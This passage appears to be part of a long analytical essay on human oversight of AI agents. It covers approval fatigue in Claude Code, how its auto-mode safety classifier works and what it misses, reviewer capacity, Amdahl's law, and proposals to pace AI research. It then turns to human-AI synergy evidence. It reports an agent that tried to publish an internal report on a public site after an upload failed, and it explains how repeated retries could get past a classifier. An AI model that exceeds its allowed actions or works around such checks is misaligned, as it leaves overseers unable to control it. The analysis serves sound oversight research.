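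The user sees the command but has to work out its effect. The command selects branches by pattern, so the user must look up which branches match to find out whether it would delete a colleague's unfinished work. Clicking "yes" is much quicker. In Anthropic's view, the agent should not have gone ahead, because the instruction was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

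### How often people say yes

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from 93 per cent in an earlier Anthropic article. Neither figure proves that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent of the commands were harmless. A test of whether people read the requests has to include some that they should refuse.

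Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

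The automated check caught 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers caught only six that the check allowed. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. Adding a human approver to the automated check would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose, so an engineer at work might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its customers could do without the interruptions. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and the difference is too large to dismiss easily on these grounds.

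Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But people who chose manual approval may have given the agent different work, and an AI model judged how harmful the actions were.

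Many people stop approving individual actions as they get used to the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. The study cautions that manual approval was the default, so some of this change may come from people changing the settings to what they already preferred. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, a shift from what Baum and Laux call gates to what they call switches.

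By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking for permission, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A product can therefore require approval for every action by default and still often be used with no one approving each action.

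### Asking only about risky actions

Anthropic changed the default in August 2026. New sessions on its individual and team plans now start in "auto mode", in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, does most of the approving. In October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The version described in the engineering article works as follows:

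1. The agent can read and search files, and edit them inside the project's folder, without a check. Users can review and reverse such edits later.
2. Other actions, such as most commands and web requests, go to the classifier. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged.
3. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the block.
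4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to turn to the user. If it is running with no user present, the program ends.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision.

The early classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. In a small sample of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

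The limit on repeated blocks matters because an agent can retry a blocked action. If it tries three versions of the same dangerous action, and each has an independent 17 per cent chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one gets through is 43 per cent (1 − 0.83³). The classifier gives much better protection if the agent stops trying the action after the first refusal.

Anthropic admits that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the computers that customers depend on. Apollo Research, a British AI-safety company, later helped to strengthen the classifier by attacking it with made-up cases. Subsequent changes reduced the share it missed from 12 to 7 per cent.

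### Approving a plan

An agent can also ask once for approval of a whole plan before it starts. If a user tells it to clean up old branches, it might propose deleting the 14 branches on the shared server that nobody has changed for a year. The user can reply in a few seconds that they meant only the branches on their own computer. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections presumably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a safety concern, but they suggest that people read the plans.

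A plan covers only what the agent expects to happen. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier stopped it. A user who had approved the plan to upload the report would not have foreseen this, so any departure from an approved plan needs a further check.

Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, extends advance approval to an AGI that might otherwise run a power station or a country's economy. Language models are partly random and sometimes wrong, so Rivelli would not let one control such a process directly. Under Rivelli's "mediated control", the AGI designs a deterministic algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input. Engineers test the program and, where feasible, prove that its most critical parts are correct. People then decide whether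 to use it, ideally through an elected body or a referendum. If they approve it, ordinary computers run it.

A city could use this method for its traffic lights. If engineers spend 80 hours reviewing a program that then makes a million decisions, that is about 0.3 seconds of review per decision, and the lights never have to wait for a person. The engineers can also test the program on past traffic, including the worst days, before it controls any junctions.

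The proposal depends on people understanding what they approve. Rivelli wants the AGI to write code in separate modules, with comments that explain each design choice. For systems that are nearly too complex for a human to understand, Rivelli suggests that expert reviewers ask the AGI for explanations. But the reviewers would then be relying on the AGI's account of a system it designed, which is little help if the AGI is mistaken or deceptive.

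Fixed rules do not guarantee predictable behaviour either. Rivelli acknowledges that some simple programs do things nobody can predict without running them, and would avoid such programs where possible and otherwise monitor them in use. Some work also doesn't suit a fixed program. A coding agent gets a different request each time, so no one could inspect all its behaviour in advance.

| What the person approves | How often the system asks | Main weakness |
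|---|---|---|
| Every action | Perhaps hundreds of times a day | The person stops reading |
| Risky actions only | Occasionally | A risk that the classifier misses never reaches the person |
| A plan | Once per task | The agent meets something that the plan did not cover |
| A finished program | Once per program | Reviewers may not understand it, and it cannot adapt to new kinds of work |

### What one reviewer can check

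Suppose an agent could make 200 requests an hour if it never had to wait, and a proper check takes 30 seconds. One person can do 120 such checks in an hour, which leaves 80 requests unchecked. To get through all 200, the person would have to average 18 seconds per request.

If the agent stops after every request, it falls even further behind. At 200 requests an hour, it works for 18 seconds between requests. With a 30-second check, each action takes 48 seconds, so the agent completes only 75 an hour. The person also has nothing to check for 18 of every 48 seconds. A second agent could use that time, but the total cannot exceed 120 actions an hour, however many agents there are. Once the total reaches that limit, each extra agent only makes the others wait longer.

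Asking about fewer actions helps more than checking each one faster. If only one action in ten needs a person's approval, the agent asks 20 times an hour and the checks take ten minutes of that hour. One reviewer could then serve six agents, but would have no spare time if several ran into trouble at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

The calculation holds only if the reviewer checks the 120th request as carefully as the first. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer working at the full 120 requests an hour sees one about every eight hours. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5 per cent of dangerous commands after 50 or more requests, and this reviewer reaches 50 in 25 minutes. Hours of harmless requests encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Anthropic has found that people use Claude Code for an average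 of 20 hours a week. At the same rate, they would make 2,400 decisions a week, two or three of them about dangerous requests.

### Amdahl's law

More reviewers can answer more requests, but they can't shorten a job in which each step waits for the one before. Amdahl's law describes this limit on how much a job can be sped up by doing parts of it in parallel.

Let the whole job originally take one unit of time, and let *h* be the share taken by human steps. The machine's share is then 1 − *h*. If the machine becomes *s* times faster and the human steps take as long as before, the new total is

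*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*.

The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1 / [*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*].

If human steps take 10 per cent of a job's original time and the rest becomes 100 times faster, the new time is 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109 of the original, so the job is 9.2 times faster. An even faster machine would reduce the 0.9/100 but not the 0.1 for the human steps, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/0.1 = 10.

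| Human share of the original time | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

In the middle row, the human steps began as 10 per cent of the job's time. Once the rest is 100 times faster, they make up 92 per cent of it (0.1/0.109), although the person works at the same speed as before. Removing the human steps would now make the job 12 times faster (0.109/0.009), compared with only 1.1 times at the start.

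The formula can underestimate the speedup if the agent has other work to do while it waits, such as another part of the same project. It can also overestimate it, because a faster agent may produce more code for a person to read, which makes the human steps take longer.

### The pressure on tools to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern used Amdahl's law to argue that people will not keep approving each action for long. The essay is a response to proposals such as Karnofsky's tool AI, which recommends actions and leaves people to carry them out.

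Part of the argument is economic. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination, and most would be happier if they didn't have to drive. In competitive work, a person can also slow decisions too much. If someone overseeing a high-speed trading program accounts for half of the delay in its decisions, speeding up the program can never make the firm trade more than twice as fast. A rival that removes the person doesn't have this limit. Gwern expects firms to accept a machine that is worse than the person in many respects if it is much better in a crucial one, such as speed or cost.

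Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A program that chooses its own training examples, decides how long to work on a problem and picks the next experiment can learn more from the same resources than one that receives a fixed dataset. An agent can always behave like a tool by giving answers and doing nothing else, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has had enough data to learn when actions don't help.

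This second part gives little reason to drop human approval. Choosing the next training example happens inside a computer, and a system could make millions of such choices freely but still need permission to send an email. Trading programs act without approval, but firms can restrict what the programs trade and how much. Many designs are possible between a program that only advises and one that may do anything.

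The economic part is harder to answer, and Claude Code is a good example of it. Users were turning off approval before Anthropic did. Business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25 per cent more proposed code changes, although the keenest users may have adopted it first. But Anthropic also had a safety reason to remove the approver, because the automated check caught more dangerous commands than people did. Removing the approver to stay competitive need not make a system less safe if the approver was catching few dangerous commands.

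### When slowness is worth its price

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the move to agents, but thinks the pressure for it will remain. The essay mentions Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose faulty software lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012. The firm could not have done business if a person had to approve each trade, but requiring approval for any unusual total might have saved it.

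An approval step is worth the delay if the reviewer catches enough dangerous actions. Suppose approvals cost a firm $400 a day in lost time, and an unchecked agent would cause a $1 million loss about once in 1,000 days, an average of $1,000 a day. A reviewer who catches 89 per cent of the dangerous actions saves $890 a day, more than twice the cost of the approvals. A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent saves only $136 a day, so the firm would lose less money without the approval step.

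A firm that makes this calculation may drop a check that society would want to keep if most of the $1 million loss falls on strangers. Even a firm that wants to keep the check may fear losing customers to a faster rival. A rule that requires the check of every competitor removes this fear, because the rival has to wait as well.

In August 2026, people disagreed about whether such a rule was practical for advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had attacked the idea of an AI regulator as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Sacks predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and a disadvantage against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Fortune replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is a good answer to the fear that rules ruin the companies that follow them,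 but it doesn't address Sacks's point that China wouldn't have to follow them. That point matters less for a hospital's scheduling software than for a race between countries to build the most powerful AI.

Legal duties of oversight usually cover the competence and authority of the person who approves each action, as well as the approval itself. If the law required only approval, a company could comply by employing someone to approve every action without checking it.

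### The human share of AI research

AI companies use agents to develop their next models, so delays in this work can slow the improvement of AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

As a rough estimate from Amdahl's law, research would go 1.35 times faster (1/0.74) if Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and people took as long as before on the other 74 per cent.

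The evaluation group METR has estimated a larger change. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure on the main benchmark measure was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

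If AI supplied 80 per cent of a doubling, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is a bigger speedup than Claude could achieve by finishing its quarter of the work instantly, which suggests that Claude also speeds up the work that people lead. The comparison is loose, because a share of the work isn't the same as a share of the time, and benchmark scores don't measure the amount of research done.

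METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers move faster.

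Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has applied similar reasoning to programming. If research also needs work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding brings only a limited gain. For instance, if coding takes half the time, even instant coding can at most double the output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

By Amdahl's law, a company gains most from removing the last few human steps, because they limit the pace far more than the first ones it automates.

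Estimates of how soon that could happen rely on extrapolation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by the writer Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This is easy to imagine because the share of research Claude led rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, but that is a short record, and Claude did this work under supervision. If people still had to supervise everything, and supervision took 5 per cent of the time the research originally took, research could go at most 20 times faster. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

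### A wait between one model and the next

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should deliberately improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. He argued that progress would still seem fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlined possible legislation. One part is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors with no human intervention or understanding.

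Under this proposal, a company would have to wait before using a new, significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Amodei would combine the waiting period with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies.

Unlike a permission request, a waiting period still works if nobody is paying attention, and faster machines cannot shorten it. If each generation of models could be built only with the help of the previous one, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. The actual limit would be looser because the company could keep using its older models during the wait.

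Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model and estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The forecast generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If a law covered only significantly more capable models, a company might be able to make many small advances without triggering the wait.

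Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei said the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström's optimistic case supposes that six more generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits would then total 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one. Lifland expects a much smaller delay, about two weeks for fully automated AI research and four for white-collar work, but calls the commitment "non-negligible" and values the practice it gives.

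A company that waits alone gives its rivals an advantage. Amodei thinks a "Race to the Top" can partly offset this, because recruits and customers favour companies with responsible practices and other companies then copy them. That may work for a 14-day wait, which puts a company at little disadvantage. Longer delays need a law. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland doubts that a slowdown in one country would be enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement.

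The value of a wait also depends on what people do during it. Evaluators could use 60 days to test the new model and ask the agency for more time if they found a problem. If they did neither, the model would start work on its successor on day 61 without anyone's approval.

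## Whether the combined system does better than its parts

A human part costs money and slows a system down, so designers usually expect better results in return. Whether the combined system does better can depend on what it is compared with. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time by themselves and 69 per cent of the time with advice from an AI system, while the AI by itself was right 73 per cent of the time. A manager who saw only the first two figures might buy the AI and keep the people, even though the AI was more accurate without them.

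The hotel-review example comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which compares combined systems with two baselines. The first is the person alone. The second is either the person alone or the machine alone, whichever does better, and a combined system that beats it shows synergy. The hotel-review system did better than the person alone but not better than the machine alone, so it did not show synergy.

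Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, turn the harder comparison into a formula. If *P*, *M* and *C* are the scores of the person, the machine and the combination, then

gain = (*C* − max(*P*, *M*)) / max(*P*, *M*).

For the hotel reviews, this gives (69 − 73)/73, a loss of about 5 per cent. The same experimenters also asked people to classify photographs of birds, with an AI that was again right 73 per cent of the time. People alone scored 81 per cent and the combination scored 90, a gain of 11 per cent.

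If the law requires a person to decide, the easier comparison, between the combined system and the person alone, is useful because it shows whether the AI helps that person. A firm that is free to use either the person or the AI alone needs the harder comparison, between the combined system and whichever of the two does better alone.

### Whose answer to trust

Synergy on a question with two possible answers requires that the person and the machine make different mistakes, and that someone or something pick the right answer when they disagree. The table shows three imaginary pairs, each working through 100 cases, of which the person gets 80 right.

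| | Equally good, different mistakes | Equally good, same mistakes | Machine better, different mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 80 | 72 |
| Only the person right | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Only the machine right | 16 | 0 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| Machine alone | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Combined, always picking the right answer | 96 | 80 | 98 |
| Combined, picking it in 60% of disagreements | 83 | 80 | 88 |

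A person and machine that make the same mistakes never disagree, so together they still score 80. The other two pairs could both gain a great deal. But if the person picks the right answer in 60 per cent of disagreements, the pair with the equally good machine beats that machine by three cases, while the pair with the better machine scores two fewer than that machine alone. To beat the better machine, the person would have to settle more than 69 per cent of disagreements correctly, because the machine alone is right in 18 of the 26.

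Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a general version of this. They assume that the final answer never differs from one that both parties gave. The combination then beats both parties if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- When the final answer follows the person against the machine, it is right more often than wrong.
- When the final answer follows the machine against the person, it is right more often than wrong.

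The person with the better machine does not meet the first condition. The person keeps the right answer in about 5 of the 8 cases that only the person got right, but wrongly overrules the machine in about 7 of the 18 that only the machine got right. Overruling the machine therefore does more harm than good, even though the person settles most disagreements correctly.

### Experiments from 2020 to mid-2023

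Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores (their standard deviation). A *g* of −0.23 means the combined systems scored 0.23 standard deviations below their baseline.

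| Combined system compared with | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better party, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better party, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better party, where people were stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better party, where AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

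AI therefore helped people considerably, but on average the better of the two working alone would have been more accurate. The tasks were either decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, or creation tasks, in which they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, too few to establish a gain, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that a machine can fill in while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

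In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that it matters which party is stronger because a person who is better at the task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This may be true, but the imaginary pairs above show that the result doesn't require it. A person who settles 60 per cent of disagreements correctly improves on the AI's results when the two are equally good at the task and worsens them when the AI is better, even though the person's judgment is the same in both cases.

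Comparing the combination with the better party is also slightly unfair to the combination, because luck affects which party scores higher. Suppose a person and a machine are each truly right 75 per cent of the time, and each measurement is typically off by three points. The higher of the two measured scores will average about 76.7, so a combination exactly as good as either will appear to lose by 1.7 points on average. This effect could explain a little of the average loss, but it could hardly explain the large loss where AI was stronger.

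The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most of them used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. None used anything like the models of 2026. The analysis also leaves out jobs that one party cannot do alone, such as getting a stuck robotaxi moving. People had the final say in more than 95 per cent of the systems. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each party in advance, and their small average gain could easily be due to chance.

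### Whether people had a chance to learn

People need to see how often a machine is right to know when to trust it. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suspected that the experiments in the same 74 papers had not given people this opportunity. For their reanalysis, two researchers independently coded each experimental condition for features that help people learn, such as practice rounds or being told the correct answer after each case. The reanalysis was first released in December 2025, and the figures here come from the May 2026 version.

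The typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on the answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 results. The researchers estimated synergy with and without feedback, averaging over many statistical models, including some that allow for publication bias.

Without feedback, the combination fell short of the better party by 0.17. With feedback, it came out ahead by 0.12. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was weak. The contrast was sharper where the AI explained its advice:

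| AI explained its advice | Results | *g* against the better party | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

It is plausible that explanations can make bad advice more persuasive and that feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe, but 24 results are a small basis for this reading. No experiment in the set randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the papers with feedback may have differed in other ways. The true benefit of feedback could also be larger, because most papers reported only an average over the whole session, which would hide any improvement towards the end.

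Learning may also have a limit. Berger and colleagues found case-by-case data for three studies, in which people learned to follow the better-performing AI when they had useful signals about it. A person who learns only to follow the AI will approach its score but never exceed it. To do better than the AI, they have to learn which cases it gets wrong. Outside the laboratory, people may wait months to find out the correct answer, or never find out.

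### Experiments with generative AI

Better models have not so far produced synergy on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their comparison with experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but did worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35 (95 per cent interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced that loss to 0.20.

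Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, so most research on people working with generative AI cannot show whether adding a person to the AI made the outcome better or worse. Small experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, which may have inflated the 0.53 figure.

Combinations did better where the two parties handled different parts of the task. This fits what the earlier analysis suggested, but it is a correlation across experiments that differed in many ways.

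AI agents did nearly all the work on this analysis, from screening abstracts to extracting numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent from a different model family checked another 30. That agent agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions after full reading, and found no errors in the extracted figures. These checks were small, but the finding closely matches the older one, which people reached by hand from an almost entirely different set of papers. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models in it were already old when it appeared.

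Averages hide cases where the combined system succeeds. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, outperformed GPT-4o alone. The small model Llama-3.1-8B did far worse than GPT-4o when each worked alone, but the gap was much smaller when each worked with a person. People seem to have made up for much of what the weaker model lacked, and they would have less to make up for with a much stronger model.

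### Chess with an ever stronger partner

Chess shows what happens to a human-computer team as the computer improves. In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year, in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a chess program, a format Kasparov called "advanced chess". The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The programs caught both players' tactical mistakes, which took away much of Kasparov's advantage.

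In 2005, people clearly still added something to chess computers. Two amateurs running several programs won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. *Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024) quotes the lesson Kasparov drew from this, that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone. That same year Arno Nickel, a German grandmaster of correspondence chess, won two games against the supercomputer Hydra and drew a third.

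Correspondence chess provides the best record since then. Players may take days over a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use any program. The table lists the champions' wins in five world finals. The data come from the ICCF's *World Championship 18 Final*, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*, The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) for the 32nd, and the ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) for the 33rd.

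| Final | Played | Champion's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 18th | From 2003 | 8 of 14 games |
| 24th | From 2009 | 6 of 16 |
| 29th | 2015–18 | 3 of 16 |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 2 of 16 |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 1 of 16 for each of ten joint champions |

Even the last few wins are weak evidence of chess skill. Of the two in the 32nd final, one came from an opponent's apparent clerical error, and the other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The remaining 120 games included one ordinary win, between two other players. In the 33rd final, 126 games were drawn, and the other ten were wins against Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who died during the tournament.

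Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, described the change from a player's point of view in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). Some years earlier, he writes, a player could still win by out-researching an opponent. In one game, the programs of the day recommended castling, which led to a drawn endgame with White a pawn ahead. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the programs to calculate. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with an opening idea that a person came up with and a computer then confirmed.

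Programs based on neural networks nearly ended this. In the 32nd final, Edwards spent dozens of moves trying to lure an opponent's pawn up the board, because he thought a program might not detect such a slow plan. The game was drawn. Edwards thinks such long manoeuvring may be the main hope people have left.

The draws show that one person with a computer can no longer beat another person with a computer. Every entrant in these finals is a person, so the results don't tell us how such a pair would do against a program alone. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, which allows a more direct comparison, a program playing by itself came first and the best human-computer team came third. That is a single event, and Kasparov still maintained that year that a team with the right operator could beat the best machine.

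A person might still prevent a rare blunder that would otherwise lose a game, and the finals would look the same. But the results no longer show any sign that the person adds playing strength. This may have as much to do with chess as with people. If good play by both sides leads to a draw and the program never loses, the person working with it can only improve the chance of winning, which depends on the opponent making a mistake.

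### Screening for breast cancer

Medicine has no such ceiling, and its trials point in different directions. The most encouraging is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, the process went like this:

1. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Mammograms with scores from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two.
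3. The radiologists could see the score, along with marks on suspicious areas in the riskier images.
4. The radiologists decided whom to call back for further tests.

Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group with standard double reading, according to results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. They did 44 per cent fewer readings, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Follow-up results in *The Lancet* in 2026 covered cancers found between screenings, which include ones that screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is evidence against the fear that fewer readings would let through a larger number of dangerous cancers.

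MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists using software can do better than radiologists alone, and in less time. But no group had its mammograms read by the software alone, so the trial is not evidence of synergy, and we can't tell from it whether the radiologists improved on the software's judgment.

### Doctors with a chatbot

Trials have compared doctors using a chatbot with doctors working without one and with the chatbot alone. In a 2024 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written descriptions of difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference works, and the other half had only the reference works. The typical score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with the chatbot and 74 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

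The doctors gained almost nothing from using the model, even though it performed very well alone. They had no training in prompting it, whereas the researchers wrote the prompts when it worked alone. The written cases also favoured the model, because someone had already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. A later trial by Goh's group in *Nature Medicine* (2025) tested 92 doctors on treatment decisions rather than diagnosis. GPT-4 raised their scores by about 6.5 points, to roughly the level of GPT-4 alone, so the combination had no measurable advantage over the model.

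Both trials used a model that is now several generations old. In October 2026, Campagner and colleagues published a newer analysis of seven medical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, apply the test from the imaginary pairs above. Synergy is likely when doctors settle more disagreements correctly than they would have by always sticking with their first diagnosis or always accepting the AI's answer, whichever is more accurate.

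| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Disagreements where the better party was right | Disagreements that doctors settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 56% | 49% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 55% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 68% | 52% |
| Inflamed bowel, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 57% | 56% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 55% | 58% |
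| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 58% | 69% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 52% | 86% |

The combination beat both the doctors and the AI in the three studies where doctors alone did slightly better than the AI, and in none of the four where the AI did better. The meta-analysis found the same pattern. But five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, whose mistakes researchers had chosen, and the two with real software both showed synergy. The X-ray result, the most impressive, is based on only 288 decisions.

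Judging by Campagner and colleagues' counts, the main problem in the four failures was that doctors deferred too little to the AI. The paper instead calls the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. In the bleeding study, doctors were at first wrong and the AI right in 1,025 cases, and the doctors switched to the right answer in only 376 of them. In the 485 cases where the doctors were at first right and the AI wrong, it misled them 75 times. The other three failures look similar. Doctors mostly stuck to their first diagnosis, and they would have scored higher by deferring more.

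A weaker party can still be useful if it doesn't make the final decision. Saghafian and Idan describe a project with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to reduce the risk that transplant patients have to return to hospital. The best expert did significantly worse than the algorithm, but an algorithm that also used the experts' intuitive judgments did better than either. The experts apparently knew something that was missing from the algorithm's data, and the algorithm could learn how much weight to give it. The work comes from Saghafian's own laboratory, so a test by other researchers would make it more convincing.

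### Averaging forecasts

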